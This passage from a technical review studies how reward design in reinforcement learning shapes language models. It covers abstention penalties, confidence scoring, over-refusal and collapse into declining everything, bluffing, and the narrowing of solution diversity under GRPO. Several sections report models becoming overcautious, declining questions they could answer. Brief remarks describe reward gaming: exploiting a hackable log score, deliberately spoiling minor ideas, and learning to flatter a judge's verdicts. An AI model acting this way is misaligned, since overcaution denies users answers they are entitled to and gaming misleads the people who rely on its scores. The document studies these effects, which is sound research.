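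The picture changes if the grader gives V points to a bold idea that works. With a Brier term at k = 1, the idea averages pV − p(1 − p) points, so it beats a safe idea that reliably pays s when

V > s/p + (1 − p).

The table uses a safe idea worth 0.3, as before.

| Chance that the bold idea works | V needed with no penalty | V needed with λ = 1 | V needed with a Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
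| 10% | 3 | 12 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 30 | 129 | 31 |

The Brier term never raises the required value by more than one point, however unlikely the idea is to work, whereas a wrong-answer penalty of 1 raises it by 99 points for the one-in-a-hundred idea. This is the strongest argument for scoring confidence instead of punishing failure, since a model loses little reward by proposing a long shot if it reports low confidence in it. The developer must still reward important successes more than routine ones. The weight on the Brier term also shouldn't exceed the smallest reward for a success, or the model could gain by deliberately spoiling minor ideas.

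This calculation assumes that someone eventually finds out whether the idea worked. In the experiments above, a program or another model could compare each answer with a known one within moments. A research proposal may take years to test, and most are never tested. Even when one is, the result may not be a clear yes or no, because an experiment can fail to show what its designer expected and still turn up something useful. Tan and colleagues note that their theory does not yet cover partial credit.

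A developer could ask a model to judge the ideas instead, but the proposing model would then learn to predict the judge's verdict. Suppose that a judge approves 60% of a certain kind of idea and only 10% of them would work. Under RLCR, a model that truthfully says 10% loses 0.25 points per idea compared with one that says 60%. Training would make the model overconfident in exactly the way that the judge is. (How well judges can recognise good ideas is a separate question.)

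Even with a perfect checker, it is hard to train a model to give accurate confidence in very unlikely ideas. An idea with a 5% chance of working is five times as promising as one with a 1% chance, but a model that confuses the two loses only 0.0016 points on average under RLCR's Brier score. The training signal is therefore very weak, and a developer would need to test hundreds of such ideas to check the model's estimates. The log score is more sensitive at these low probabilities. At full weight, a model that gives 5% when the true chance is 1% loses about 0.025 points, roughly fifteen times as much, but the log score is also hackable at that weight. At the safer weight of 0.19, the loss is about three times the Brier loss.

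A developer could instead train on questions with quick answers and hope that the honesty carries over to research ideas. RLCR roughly halved calibration error on unfamiliar tasks, which offers some support for this approach. But those tasks also had known answers, and good calibration on one of them can be a coincidence. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, the correctness-trained model looked well calibrated only because its stated confidence was always between 85% and 100% and about 90% of its answers happened to be right.

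## Do models learn the caution that a penalty implies?

A wrong-answer penalty of λ implies that a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Training only makes high-scoring outputs more common and does not give the model this rule, so the resulting model may be more or less cautious than the payoffs justify. Stating the penalty in the prompt had little effect on most models, even when it was 100 points, so several groups have put the penalty into the training reward instead.

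### Fewer errors at a rising price

Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the rest always lie. The model had to work out which of five, six or seven islanders told the truth, or reply "I don't know". They repeated the training with λ at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, using the version of GRPO that only centres the rewards, for which the threshold formula is exact.

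With λ at 0, the model almost never declined a puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With λ at 1, 2 or 5, the reported error rate fell below 2%, and the models declined roughly 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. In a separate test, the λ = 1 model got 77.5% of the puzzles right and declined 19.5%, which leaves a slightly higher error rate of 3%. The λ = 0 model got 84% right and 16% wrong. The penalty therefore reduced wrong answers by about 13 per hundred puzzles and right answers by six or seven.

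About 80 steps into a 312-step run, the λ = 10 model was declining 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 it was declining 10% of them but still more than 95% of the hard ones, and its error rate ended below 1%. The λ = 20 model ended up declining every puzzle.

The same reward had a milder effect on mathematics. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table gives averages over 16 attempts at each of 2,538 problems.

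| λ | Answer threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 removed 5.2 wrong answers per hundred problems and only 0.9 right ones. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 wrong answers, but also 19 right ones. At a penalty of ten points per error, the second increase still improves the score, but only by about 6 points per hundred problems.

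If training had matched caution to the payoffs exactly, each model would have outscored the others at the penalty it was trained with. The models trained with λ = 0, 1 and 10 did. But the λ = 1 model beat the λ = 2 model at a penalty of 2, and the λ = 2 model beat the λ = 5 model at a penalty of 5, both by 0.01 points per question or less. The λ = 2 and λ = 5 models were slightly too cautious for their own penalties.

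The grader also made mistakes. Between 10% and 21% of the answers it marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation, such as a fraction typeset differently. A model under a heavy penalty would therefore have some reason to be cautious about grading errors as well as its own mathematical errors.

### Which questions the models decline

A model could cut its errors by declining questions at random. To rule this out, Mohamadi and colleagues took the problems that each MATH model declined at least half the time and measured the λ = 0 model's accuracy on them. That model was right on 88.5% of the whole set, but on only 34% of the 154 problems that the λ = 1 model declined and 75% of the 878 that the λ = 10 model declined. Those last two rates are below the respective answer thresholds of 50% and 91%, so on average the abstentions were justified.

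Some individual abstentions were more cautious than the penalty warranted. The λ = 0 model solved one of the island puzzles on every attempt, yet the λ = 10 model declined it 72% of the time. The λ = 0 model solved another on 84% of attempts, but the λ = 1 model declined it 53% of the time, even though a penalty of 1 justifies abstaining only when the chance of a correct answer is below 50%. Mohamadi and colleagues chose these puzzles as illustrations, so these examples don't show how common such overcaution is.

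The models' stated reasons also suggest that they were not simply estimating their chances of success. In 59% of 44 abstentions on the puzzles, the models cited time or effort, with phrases such as "this is taking too long", and in 23% they said that the puzzle was too hard. The training set-up may explain this. Before training, the model exceeded the limit of 4,096 tokens (fragments of text) on about 90% of the hard puzzles, and an overlong reply received 1.5 times the penalty for a wrong answer. So the model was partly learning to give up before it reached the limit.

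Kalai and colleagues hope for a single model that adjusts to whatever penalty the question states. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by drawing the penalty λ at random from the five values in the table and stating it in each MATH prompt. The model did abstain more when the stated penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better. Much of the variation in the penalty seems to have acted as noise around that average.

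They also tested Damani and colleagues' RLCR reward, which scores a model's stated confidence. The model trained this way always answered, and the researchers then discarded any answer whose stated confidence fell below the threshold for a given λ. An honest confidence score should in principle work for every user, however strict their threshold. With no penalty, the two methods did equally well, but with λ at 10, RLCR did much worse, giving 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong answers, compared with 62.9% and 2.8% for the model trained at that penalty. Thresholds of 67% and 83% led to almost the same decisions under RLCR, which suggests that its stated confidences were too coarse for fine distinctions.

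### When reinforcement learning adds little

Terven and colleagues had less success with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset, using four versions of a reward with an answer threshold, and ran each version three times. The versions differed in how many answers the algorithm compared at once and in whether the model practised each question under one threshold or several. One version stated different thresholds in the prompt but always applied the same threshold in the reward. None of these changes produced a consistent gain.

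Training a separate selector to decide which answers to release, while leaving the answering model unchanged, did help. The selector was a small add-on to a copy of the model. It learned from 8,000 of the original model's answers to predict whether an answer was right, and the researchers then calibrated its predictions on 500 further questions. The system released an answer only if the selector's estimate exceeded the threshold. The researchers tested thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 (equivalent to a λ of about 1.9 and 5.7).

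They compared the selector with a simpler filter that used the original model's own estimate of whether its answer was right, also calibrated. The selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among the released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per hundred questions, both systems released about 4.5 wrong answers, but the selector released about 26 right ones and the filter about 16. A partial check by human reviewers supported the result, which matters because the automatic grader accepted only exact matches. (On a second dataset, the selector still scored below a system that never answers.)

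This doesn't show that penalties fail to teach caution. All four versions penalised errors, so the lack of clear differences between them is weak evidence about the penalty's effect. The runs were also short, with 504 questions and about 12,000 generated answers each, compared with about 640,000 answers in each puzzle run. Practice also probably helps less with trivia than with logic puzzles, because a model cannot recall a fact it never learned.

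The selector also doesn't make the model more timid. It works on finished answers, so it leaves the range of answers the model produces unchanged. No penalty in the model's own reward can guarantee this.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also trains the answering model, using one fixed reward that Mohamadi and colleagues consider close to a λ of 1. Terven and colleagues caution against comparing *TruthRL*'s gains directly with their own, because it used different data and settings and a language model as the grader.

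### One success rate for every question

Training can also make a model abstain on questions it could have answered. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B, on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for abstaining. An abstention reward of *a* is equivalent to a λ of (1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*).

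| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Granite: right | Granite: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 15.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41.0% |

Granite went from answering nearly everything to answering nothing over a fairly narrow range of penalties, while Qwen changed gradually. Their starting accuracy may explain the difference. When Granite could not abstain, it got 46.8% of the questions right, so it would break even at a penalty λ of 0.468/0.532, or about 0.9. For Qwen, at 67.5%, the break-even penalty is about 2.1, higher than any that Jha and colleagues tried. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are rough, but Granite's change is too large to be sampling error.

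Bottman and Oblomkov turned this kind of break-even calculation into a prediction. In their general case, abstaining pays b, a right answer pays r and a wrong answer pays nothing, which on the usual scale is a penalty of

λ = b / (r − b).

They predict that attempts will survive training if pr/b is greater than 1. This is the usual threshold for answering, except that p is the model's average success rate before training rather than its chance of being right on a particular question. The average works as a predictor if training mostly shifts a single general readiness to answer.

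To test this, they trained their small grade-school math model with penalties above and below its break-even point of about 2.3. The table shows how often the model abstained on 500 new problems after 100 training steps. Before training, it abstained 2% of the time.

| λ | pr/b | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (two runs) | 1.9 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 1.08 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 0.94 | 6% |
| 9.4 (two runs) | 0.78 | 99% or more |

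At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems that it had solved in all eight attempts before training, which a well-judged policy would have answered. At the lower penalties it made the opposite mistake and still answered most of the problems on which its chance of success was below the threshold. The model mostly answered or declined regardless of its chance of success, though it was somewhat selective at λ = 2.9, where it declined 11% of the problems that it had solved in at most five of eight attempts and 1% of the others.

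The run with a penalty of 2.9 also contradicted the prediction. The model kept answering even though the penalty was above the break-even point. Its accuracy had improved in time.

### A race between caution and practice

A model's success rate can rise during training, but only if the model keeps trying. Below the threshold, this creates a race:

1. While pr is less than b, any group that contains both attempts and abstentions favours abstention on average, so attempts become rarer.
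2. The remaining attempts still teach the model something, because the algorithm reinforces those that succeed.
3. If the success rate passes b/r while attempts are still fairly common, training begins to favour them again.
4. If attempts disappear first, no differences in reward remain to learn from, so the model stays silent.

In the run with λ at 2.9, the model needed 75% accuracy and passed that level within 40 steps. With λ at 9.4, it needed 90% but had reached only 77% in one run and 80% in the other when it stopped answering. Early caution can therefore keep a model from practising skills it might have learned. Accuracy also rose to 79% in the runs with λ at 0.6, where the model hardly ever abstained, so skipping hard problems does not fully explain the improvement.

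Bottman and Oblomkov used a different task to isolate the effect of practice. A 3-billion-parameter model decided whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules. If it answered that the conclusion did not follow, it had to list everything that did, and a program checked the list. A valid list earned r. The model earned b if it claimed without proof that the conclusion followed, whether or not the claim was true. A false claim is a bluff, which differs from admitting ignorance, but the arithmetic is the same because in both cases the model chooses between a sure reward and a harder attempt.

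The experiment compared two rewards. The first used the checker. The second was a lottery that gave r with a probability of 77%, the model's starting success rate, regardless of the list's quality. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but only the checker gave more as the model improved.

At a pr/b of 0.95, the model needed to raise its success rate from 77% to about 81%. In all four runs with the checker, honest answers on the problems where bluffing was possible fell at first, to 6% in one run, and then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. In all four runs with the lottery, they fell to 1% or less and stayed there. At a pr/b of 0.80, the model would have needed a success rate of about 97%, and honest answers collapsed even in the runs with the checker. Practice therefore restores honest answers only if the model's success rate starts just below the level it needs.

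Bottman and Oblomkov also simulated the race and recorded the simulation's forecast for a harder version of the task before those runs finished. The forecast gave each run with the checker a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. All three lottery runs collapsed, and none of the three checker runs recovered fully, though they ended at 20% to 47% honest. Such a forecast is better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards, but three runs of each kind is a small test.

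Training changed the collapsed models' answers, but the models still had the relevant knowledge. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations to tell whether a conclusion followed. In ten collapsed models, the same classifier still ranked a conclusion that followed above one that didn't 92% to 99% of the time.

The race would also explain why the λ = 10 puzzle model nearly stopped answering easy puzzles and then resumed. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that its attempts may have improved just in time, while those of the λ = 20 model did not. Both accounts could be true. Rerunning the puzzles with a lottery would show how much of the recovery depended on practice, but nobody has done this. Bottman and Oblomkov did not run a lottery for abstention either.

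Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis applies to GRPO without division by the standard deviation. The division changes the effective penalty for a model that almost always abstains. Suppose a group of eight outputs contains one answer and seven abstentions. The answer's advantage is about 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ, because the division cancels the size of the reward difference between the answer and the abstentions. The answer threshold therefore becomes 50%, even if the developer intended 91%. Bottman and Oblomkov credit this result to Che and colleagues, whose 2026 paper describes how penalised models collapse into refusing everything.

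### Paying one verdict too much

During training, a model stops making attempts that earn too little reward. Developers can counter this, up to a point, by raising the reward for successful attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two small coding models to judge whether programs were correct. Half the programs had bugs. Answering "correct" always earned 0.3 points, and answering "buggy" earned r points if the model supplied an input on which the program failed.

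The two kinds of program interfere with each other. Training a model to say "correct" about correct programs also makes it likelier to say so about buggy ones. At the start, the honest verdict on buggy programs becomes more common only if

pr/b > 1 + κ,

where κ is the pull from the correct programs, relative to the push on the buggy ones. (The p in this condition is an average that gives more weight to programs on which the model still wavers.) From measurements before training, the researchers estimated that the honest verdict would rise from the start only if pr/b, using the ordinary success rate, was above about 2.1. At 1.25, one model went from catching 66% of the buggy programs to catching none within 30 steps. It had recovered to 39% by step 100, because κ shrinks once the model has settled its verdicts on the correct programs.

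The interference also runs the other way. The table shows what happened after 100 steps when successful bug reports paid more.

| Model | pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | before training | 66% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 2 | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 3 | 93% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | before training | 65% | 74% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 | 66% | 78% |
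| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models found more bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy, even though that answer could never earn a reward on a correct program. Rewarding honest bug reports had also led to false alarms. Bottman and Oblomkov had predicted a ceiling of about 2.2 from the same measurements. The results fit that prediction, but each comes from a single run.

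A training set that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions has a similar structure, because "I don't know" is right for some questions and gives up a correct answer on others. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) paired each question with one passage that contained the answer and another that did not. Most of the 39 models tested erred by answering from the inadequate passage. Training on more examples with answers made this worse. Training on more examples of abstention made models invent less, but they also declined questions that the passage did answer. So the mix of questions can shift a model's caution even if the rewards and penalties stay the same.

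What a model learns also depends on its initial behavior. Jha and colleagues found that Granite almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics, and reinforcement learning alone left its abstention rate at zero, since the algorithm can only reinforce an output that sometimes appears. They then gave the model examples that replaced its wrong answers with "I don't know" before continuing with reinforcement learning. The examples made the model too cautious, and further training with a light penalty did not correct this. At a λ of 0.33, which calls for answering above a 25% chance of success, the new version abstained on 44% of the problems and got 21% right, while the original model, with no way to abstain, got 50% right. Under that scoring, the new version earned 0.10 points per problem and the original earned 0.33.

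### Generous first, then strict

The race suggests raising the penalty only after the model's success rate has improved enough, a schedule Bottman and Oblomkov call "generous, then cut". The developer first trains the model with a checker, keeping pr/b comfortably above 1 but below the ceiling, so that the success rate rises. Once the success rate is high enough to put pr/b above 1 at the intended payoffs, the developer switches to those payoffs.

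They tested the schedule on the harder version of the facts-and-rules task. The base model succeeded 66% of the time, and preliminary training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists raised this to 77%. The intended payoffs were equivalent to a λ of 2.6, which is above the base model's break-even penalty of about 2.0 but below the improved model's of about 3.3.

| Starting point | Lowest honesty during 160 steps | Honesty at the end |
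|---|---|---|
| Base model (three runs) | 4% to 15% | 20% to 47% |
| Improved model (three runs) | 67% to 80% | 78% to 82% |

On the easier version, a generous phase of 100 steps kept honesty between 89% and 99% after the cut. In models that trained at the strict payoffs from the start, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering.

The checker also mattered in the generous phase. When a lottery replaced it, the model's success rate did not improve. After the cut to strict payoffs, with the checker now in use, the model's honesty fell to 29% and then recovered to 83%. The recovery suggests that waiting for the ratio to pass 1 may be slightly too cautious.

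The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small penalty λ and raise it no further than p/(1 − p), where p is the model's current success rate. In the grade-school mathematics runs, accuracy rose from about 70% to 79%, which would have raised the highest safe penalty from 2.3 to about 3.8. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this, but they cite *KARL* (2026), which separates exploration from training in abstention because a fixed reward with a penalty had made models too cautious early on, and the caution persisted.

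### When silence is the right answer

A model that declines nearly every question is not necessarily too cautious for its penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on the MedMCQA medical questions. With a penalty of λ = 10 points per error, it declined 99.6% of them. The best available comparison is their λ = 5 model, which answered 7% of the questions and got 87% of those right. Under the ten-point penalty, even that cautious model would have lost an average of 0.03 points per question, so declining was the better policy.

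The λ = 20 puzzle model also declined everything and scored zero, but it could have done much better. The λ = 10 model, which was the same size and trained on the same puzzles, would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle if scored at a penalty of 20. Training at λ = 20 had therefore failed to find a better policy that a model of that size could learn.

A penalty above the break-even point does not always stop a model from answering. With no penalty, Qwen3-1.7B got about half of the medical questions right, which gives a break-even penalty (λ) of 1. With λ at 2, it still answered 21% of the questions and was right on 75.5% of those. Granite, with similar accuracy on the same dataset, stopped answering at a λ of 1.86. The break-even calculation assumes that a model treats all questions alike, but the Qwen model had learned to pick out the ones it was more likely to get right. It is unclear why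 Qwen learned to do this and Granite did not. Mohamadi and colleagues, who trained the Qwen model, used more questions and began with a warm-up phase without the heavy penalty, which may have helped.

A model's caution is therefore most likely to match the payoffs when the model can distinguish attempts that will probably succeed from those that will probably fail, and when its success rate passes the threshold while it is still making attempts. A heavy penalty at the start of training makes both conditions less likely, because a model that stops making attempts gets no evidence about which ones would have worked.

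Bold ideas would be especially vulnerable to a penalty. If the only alternative is silence, an idea with a one-in-ten chance of success breaks even at a λ of 0.11, so a penalty that barely affects a mathematics model could eliminate such ideas before the model learned to improve them. The generous schedule might help by giving large rewards for bold successes until they become more common. But it needs a checker that can recognise those successes, and a judge whose approval had little to do with an idea's quality would have much the same effect as the lottery.

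## Which part of the reward narrows a model's range of solutions?

A heavy penalty for failures can make a model stop answering, but training can also narrow the range of solutions from a model that answers everything. The model becomes more reliable but its solutions become less varied, and the ideas it drops are likely to include unusual ones. The cause could be the penalty for failures, the reinforcement of successes, or the practice of maximising the average reward. Experiments in mathematics mostly point to the reinforcement of successes. Maximising the average matters more for research ideas, because some kinds of idea succeed much more often than others.

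### Better at one attempt, worse at 256

The usual measure of a model's range is pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. A model gains little from extra attempts unless it varies its approach.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Their tests covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the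 share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) kept falling.

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer to a math problem by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

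Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR helped models find solutions they could already reach, but taught them no fundamentally new ways of reasoning. They also tested two simpler explanations for the narrowing. When they made the trained model's outputs as random as the base model's, this reversed only part of the narrowing. Pass@128 became much worse when they penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, although such a penalty might be expected to preserve variety.

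Their conclusion applied to the training methods of early 2025, and later work has weakened it. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites the ProRL project as evidence that longer training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes a middle position, that RLVR may teach models to combine skills from pretraining, but it is unclear how far it can teach completely new ones.

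A falling pass@256 also doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains. If each attempt at a problem has a one-in-eight chance of success, at least one of 256 attempts is almost certain to succeed. So once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, more training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256. But that training can make the model's solutions more alike and make it worse at other problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

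During training, the model began to solve some problems that it had previously failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems with no successes in the group. This raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

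When every answer in a group was wrong, the updates could only make those answers less likely. In that experiment, penalizing failures widened the model's range of solutions.

### Training on successes alone and failures alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves of the reward separately. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only to make its right answers more likely, and another only to make its wrong answers less likely. The training used 7,500 competition problems, with eight attempts at each. The table shows the share of problems solved in 1 attempt and in 256, on three sets of competition problems.

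| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC 2023, 1 | AMC 2023, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 62.6% | 92.5% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 100% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% | 61.7% | 97.5% |
| Both, with right answers at one tenth weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% | 62.0% | 97.5% |

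The model trained only on right answers did worse than the untrained model at 256 attempts on all three tests. On MATH it was already behind at four attempts, with 81.6% against 83.7%. The model trained only on wrong answers came within a point of GRPO's single-attempt accuracy and matched or beat the untrained model at 256 attempts. AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences there amount to a few problems. A score of 53.3% is 16 problems, and 43.3% is 13.

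Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode switched off. Training on wrong answers alone raised its first-attempt score on the MATH problems to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% the model already achieved with thinking switched on. Training on right answers alone brought no improvement.

Their explanation is that training on one answer also changes the probabilities of answers the model did not give. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Reinforcing a right answer raises the scores of its tokens and lowers the scores of the alternatives, including those that would also have led to a right answer. Punishing a wrong answer instead raises the scores of the alternatives, each in proportion to its current probability. Learning from failures also stops on a problem once the model always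 solves it.

A small example shows how much of this depends on chance. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 60% of the time and by a rarer one 30% of the time, and makes a mistake the other 10%. The table shows approximately how one update changes these probabilities, in percentage points, under the simplest update rule with a step size of 0.1.

| The model's answer | How often | Common method | Rarer method | Mistake |
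|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common method, reinforced | 60% | +1.56 | −1.32 | −0.24 |
| Rarer method, reinforced | 30% | −2.64 | +2.58 | +0.06 |
| Mistake, punished | 10% | +1.44 | −0.18 | −1.26 |

If we weight each row by how often it happens, training on successes alone and training on failures alone have the same average effect. Both raise the common method by 0.14 points per answer and lower the rarer one by 0.02. The two averages must match because rewards of 1 and 0 differ from rewards of 0 and −1 only by a constant.

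Reinforcing a success lowers the rarer method's probability by 1.32 points if the model happened to use the more common method, and raises it by 2.58 if it used the rarer one. Punishing the mistake barely changes it. With only eight answers per problem, an unlucky run can make the rarer method so improbable that the model stops using it, which leaves training with no examples of it to reinforce.

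Zhu and colleagues' best recipe gave right answers a tenth of the usual weight and did not centre the rewards on the group's average. GRPO does centre them, and with only two possible rewards, this would cancel the change in balance between right and wrong answers. The results therefore don't mean that developers can preserve variety just by setting a larger wrong-answer penalty.

Punishing failures also has drawbacks. In the last row of the table, most of the probability taken from the mistake goes to the common method, and the rarer one loses a little too. *SPS* (2026) calls this the squeezing effect, and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that rewarding right answers and punishing wrong ones both push probability towards the model's top candidate. *ResRL* (2026) adds that wrong answers can overlap in content with right ones, so punishing them may harm the right ones too.

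Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone, but not with the weighted mixture. They worked mainly with Qwen models, which reason well even before this training. A weaker model might have fewer good alternatives to its wrong answers.

### How rare solutions get lost

If every right answer earns the same reward, a model can maximise its average reward without narrowing its range of solutions, because always giving the same right answer earns exactly as much as varying among many (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*). The narrowing comes from the feedback that Sinha and colleagues described, in which training reinforces common solutions more often than rare ones. In Lochab and colleagues' simulation, GRPO settled on one right answer even when several had started out equally likely, and which one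 it was depended on chance. When they penalised uneven use of right answers in real models, pass@64 on one competition test rose by up to 10 points.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often an update misses a rare solution. Let μ be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the chance that it is right by a particular rare method, and N the number of attempts in a group. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers, so that GRPO learns from it, but no answer by the rare method, is

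(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

With μ at 50% and τ at 5%, this chance is 45% for groups of 2, 71% for groups of 4, 66% for groups of 8 and 19% for groups of 32. In very small groups the answers often all agree, so training on them leaves the model unchanged. Large groups usually include the rare method. The risk is greatest at the group sizes in between, which developers often use to save computing power.

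Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with different group sizes. The table gives averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
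| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

All the GRPO runs used the same kind of reward, but pass@256 ranged from 64.1% to 75.0%, so the reward values alone can't explain the narrowing. With groups of 2, the trained model beat the untrained one at 256 attempts, contrary to the pattern Yue and colleagues reported.

F-GRPO gives less weight to problems that the model already solves often. It multiplies each group's update by (1 − m)^γ, where m is the share of right answers and γ is usually 0.5. With γ at 0.5, a group with seven right answers out of eight counts for 0.35 of its usual weight, and a group with one right answer for 0.94. Plyusov and colleagues tested this weighting with three training algorithms on each of three models. Average pass@256 on mathematics rose in all nine cases, by between 0.3 and 8.1 points.

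Some of the benefit may come from smaller updates. In the Qwen2.5-7B experiment, ordinary GRPO with a lower learning rate reached 69.2% on mathematics, most of the way to F-GRPO's 70.3%. But on tests outside mathematics it reached 57.9%, compared with 63.3% for F-GRPO and 55.9% for GRPO at the usual rate.

A model can also lose range when each problem has only one solution. Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes with one accepted route each. Depending on the group size, pass@256 ended between 67% and 77% with GRPO, and between 76% and 97% with F-GRPO. The model had no alternative routes to lose, so any narrowing meant that it could no longer solve some mazes. This may be because easily solved problems dominate the updates, and learning from them can interfere with problems that the model rarely solves (*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, 2025).

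Some narrowing happens even when the reward contains no information. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied training in which a coin toss decided each reward. They found that the model's outputs still became less varied, and they attribute this to clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how much one update can change a token's probability.

Developers can also reward variety directly. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gave a bonus to answers that differed from the rest of the group in the model's internal representations. This eliminated the loss at large k (many attempts per problem). *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) encourages variety among right answers and discourages it among wrong ones. In Plyusov and colleagues' comparison on mathematics, that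 method scored higher than F-GRPO at 256 attempts, reaching 73.8%, but about a point lower at one attempt.

### When the reward is the result of an experiment

A mathematics grader usually gives every right answer the same reward, but some research ideas work much better than others. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that measures how well a model's ideas work by running them as experiments. The model describes an idea in ordinary language, and a coding model turns it into changes to an existing program. The coding model writes ten drafts of the changes in parallel and revises those that don't fit the program. The system then runs the changed program on graphics chips and records the result.

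They used two problems from AI research:

- In the post-training task, the model had to improve a GRPO program that teaches mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The score was that small model's accuracy, which was 0.480 with the original program.
- In the pretraining task, it had to improve a program that trains a small language model for 25 minutes. The score was 1 divided by the final loss, a measure of prediction error. The original program had a loss of 3.255, which gives a score of 0.307.

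Si and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas, with a single prompt for each task. In each round, the model proposed 256 ideas for post-training or 128 for pretraining, and each idea's score was its reward. Ideas that failed to run received 0, and no reward was negative.

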